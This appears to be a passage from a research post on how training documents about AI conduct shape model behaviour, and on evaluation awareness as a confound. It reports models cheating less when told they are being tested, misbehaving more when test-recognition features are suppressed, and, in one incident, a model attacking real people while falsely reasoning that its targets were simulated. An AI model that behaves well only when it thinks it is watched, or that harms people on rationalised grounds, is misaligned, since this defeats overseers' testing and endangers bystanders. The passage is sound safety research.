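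A newer model responded to a much smaller cue. In a quick and tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, a shift of 1.9 in log-odds, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%, a shift of 0.2. That difference between two releases is as large as most of the document effects that researchers are trying to compare.

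Paired prompts are the simplest control. Researchers can run each scenario with no added line, with a line announcing a test, with a line stating the test's true objective, and with a line stating a false objective. If the documents' effect is about the same in all four cases, it is unlikely to be explained by models recognizing the test. Researchers can also train some models on documents about AI testing that don't show any AI system behaving well or badly, to separate the effect of learning about tests from that of learning about conduct.

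Researchers can also try to suppress recognition directly. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Doing this to models with and without the documents would show how much of the documents' effect remains when recognition is suppressed. Weakening these features may also disturb other things the model relies on, so researchers should weaken unrelated features as a comparison.

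More realistic tests would also help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes the openings of real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. Academic groups could do something similar with public collections of conversations. But ordinary conversations rarely contain opportunities for serious misbehaviour, so the measured rates of it would be low and the log-odds noisy.

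Simply discarding every case in which a model mentions a test would be a mistake, because if the documents change how often that happens, the remaining cases are no longer comparable between the two models. What a model writes about its situation may also be an excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In re-creations of the incident, the model often gave invalid grounds for thinking that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

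### Existing plans and cheaper first steps

Some of this work can start with existing models. Tice and colleagues have released their models and documents, and Minder and colleagues have released theirs along with copies saved during pretraining. Other groups could give these models contrary examples and new tests without pretraining anything. For larger models, Baines and colleagues found a shortcut they call grafting. They train a base model on the documents, then add the resulting change in its parameters to a version that its developer has already turned into an assistant. Grafting was a good enough proxy in their early experiments to show whether a setting was worth a full midtraining run.

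Neither group that pretrained models from scratch has published a design for a full sweep. Tice and colleagues list scaling laws as future work. Minder and colleagues call testing at a larger scale the most important next step and say they are pursuing it. If their next model again has both more parameters and more tokens, it will extend the trend without showing which of the two causes it. They could learn more about the cause by training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with and without the reflections. Judging by the 6.9-billion-parameter runs, training both models would take about 9,000 H100-hours and cost roughly $16,000.
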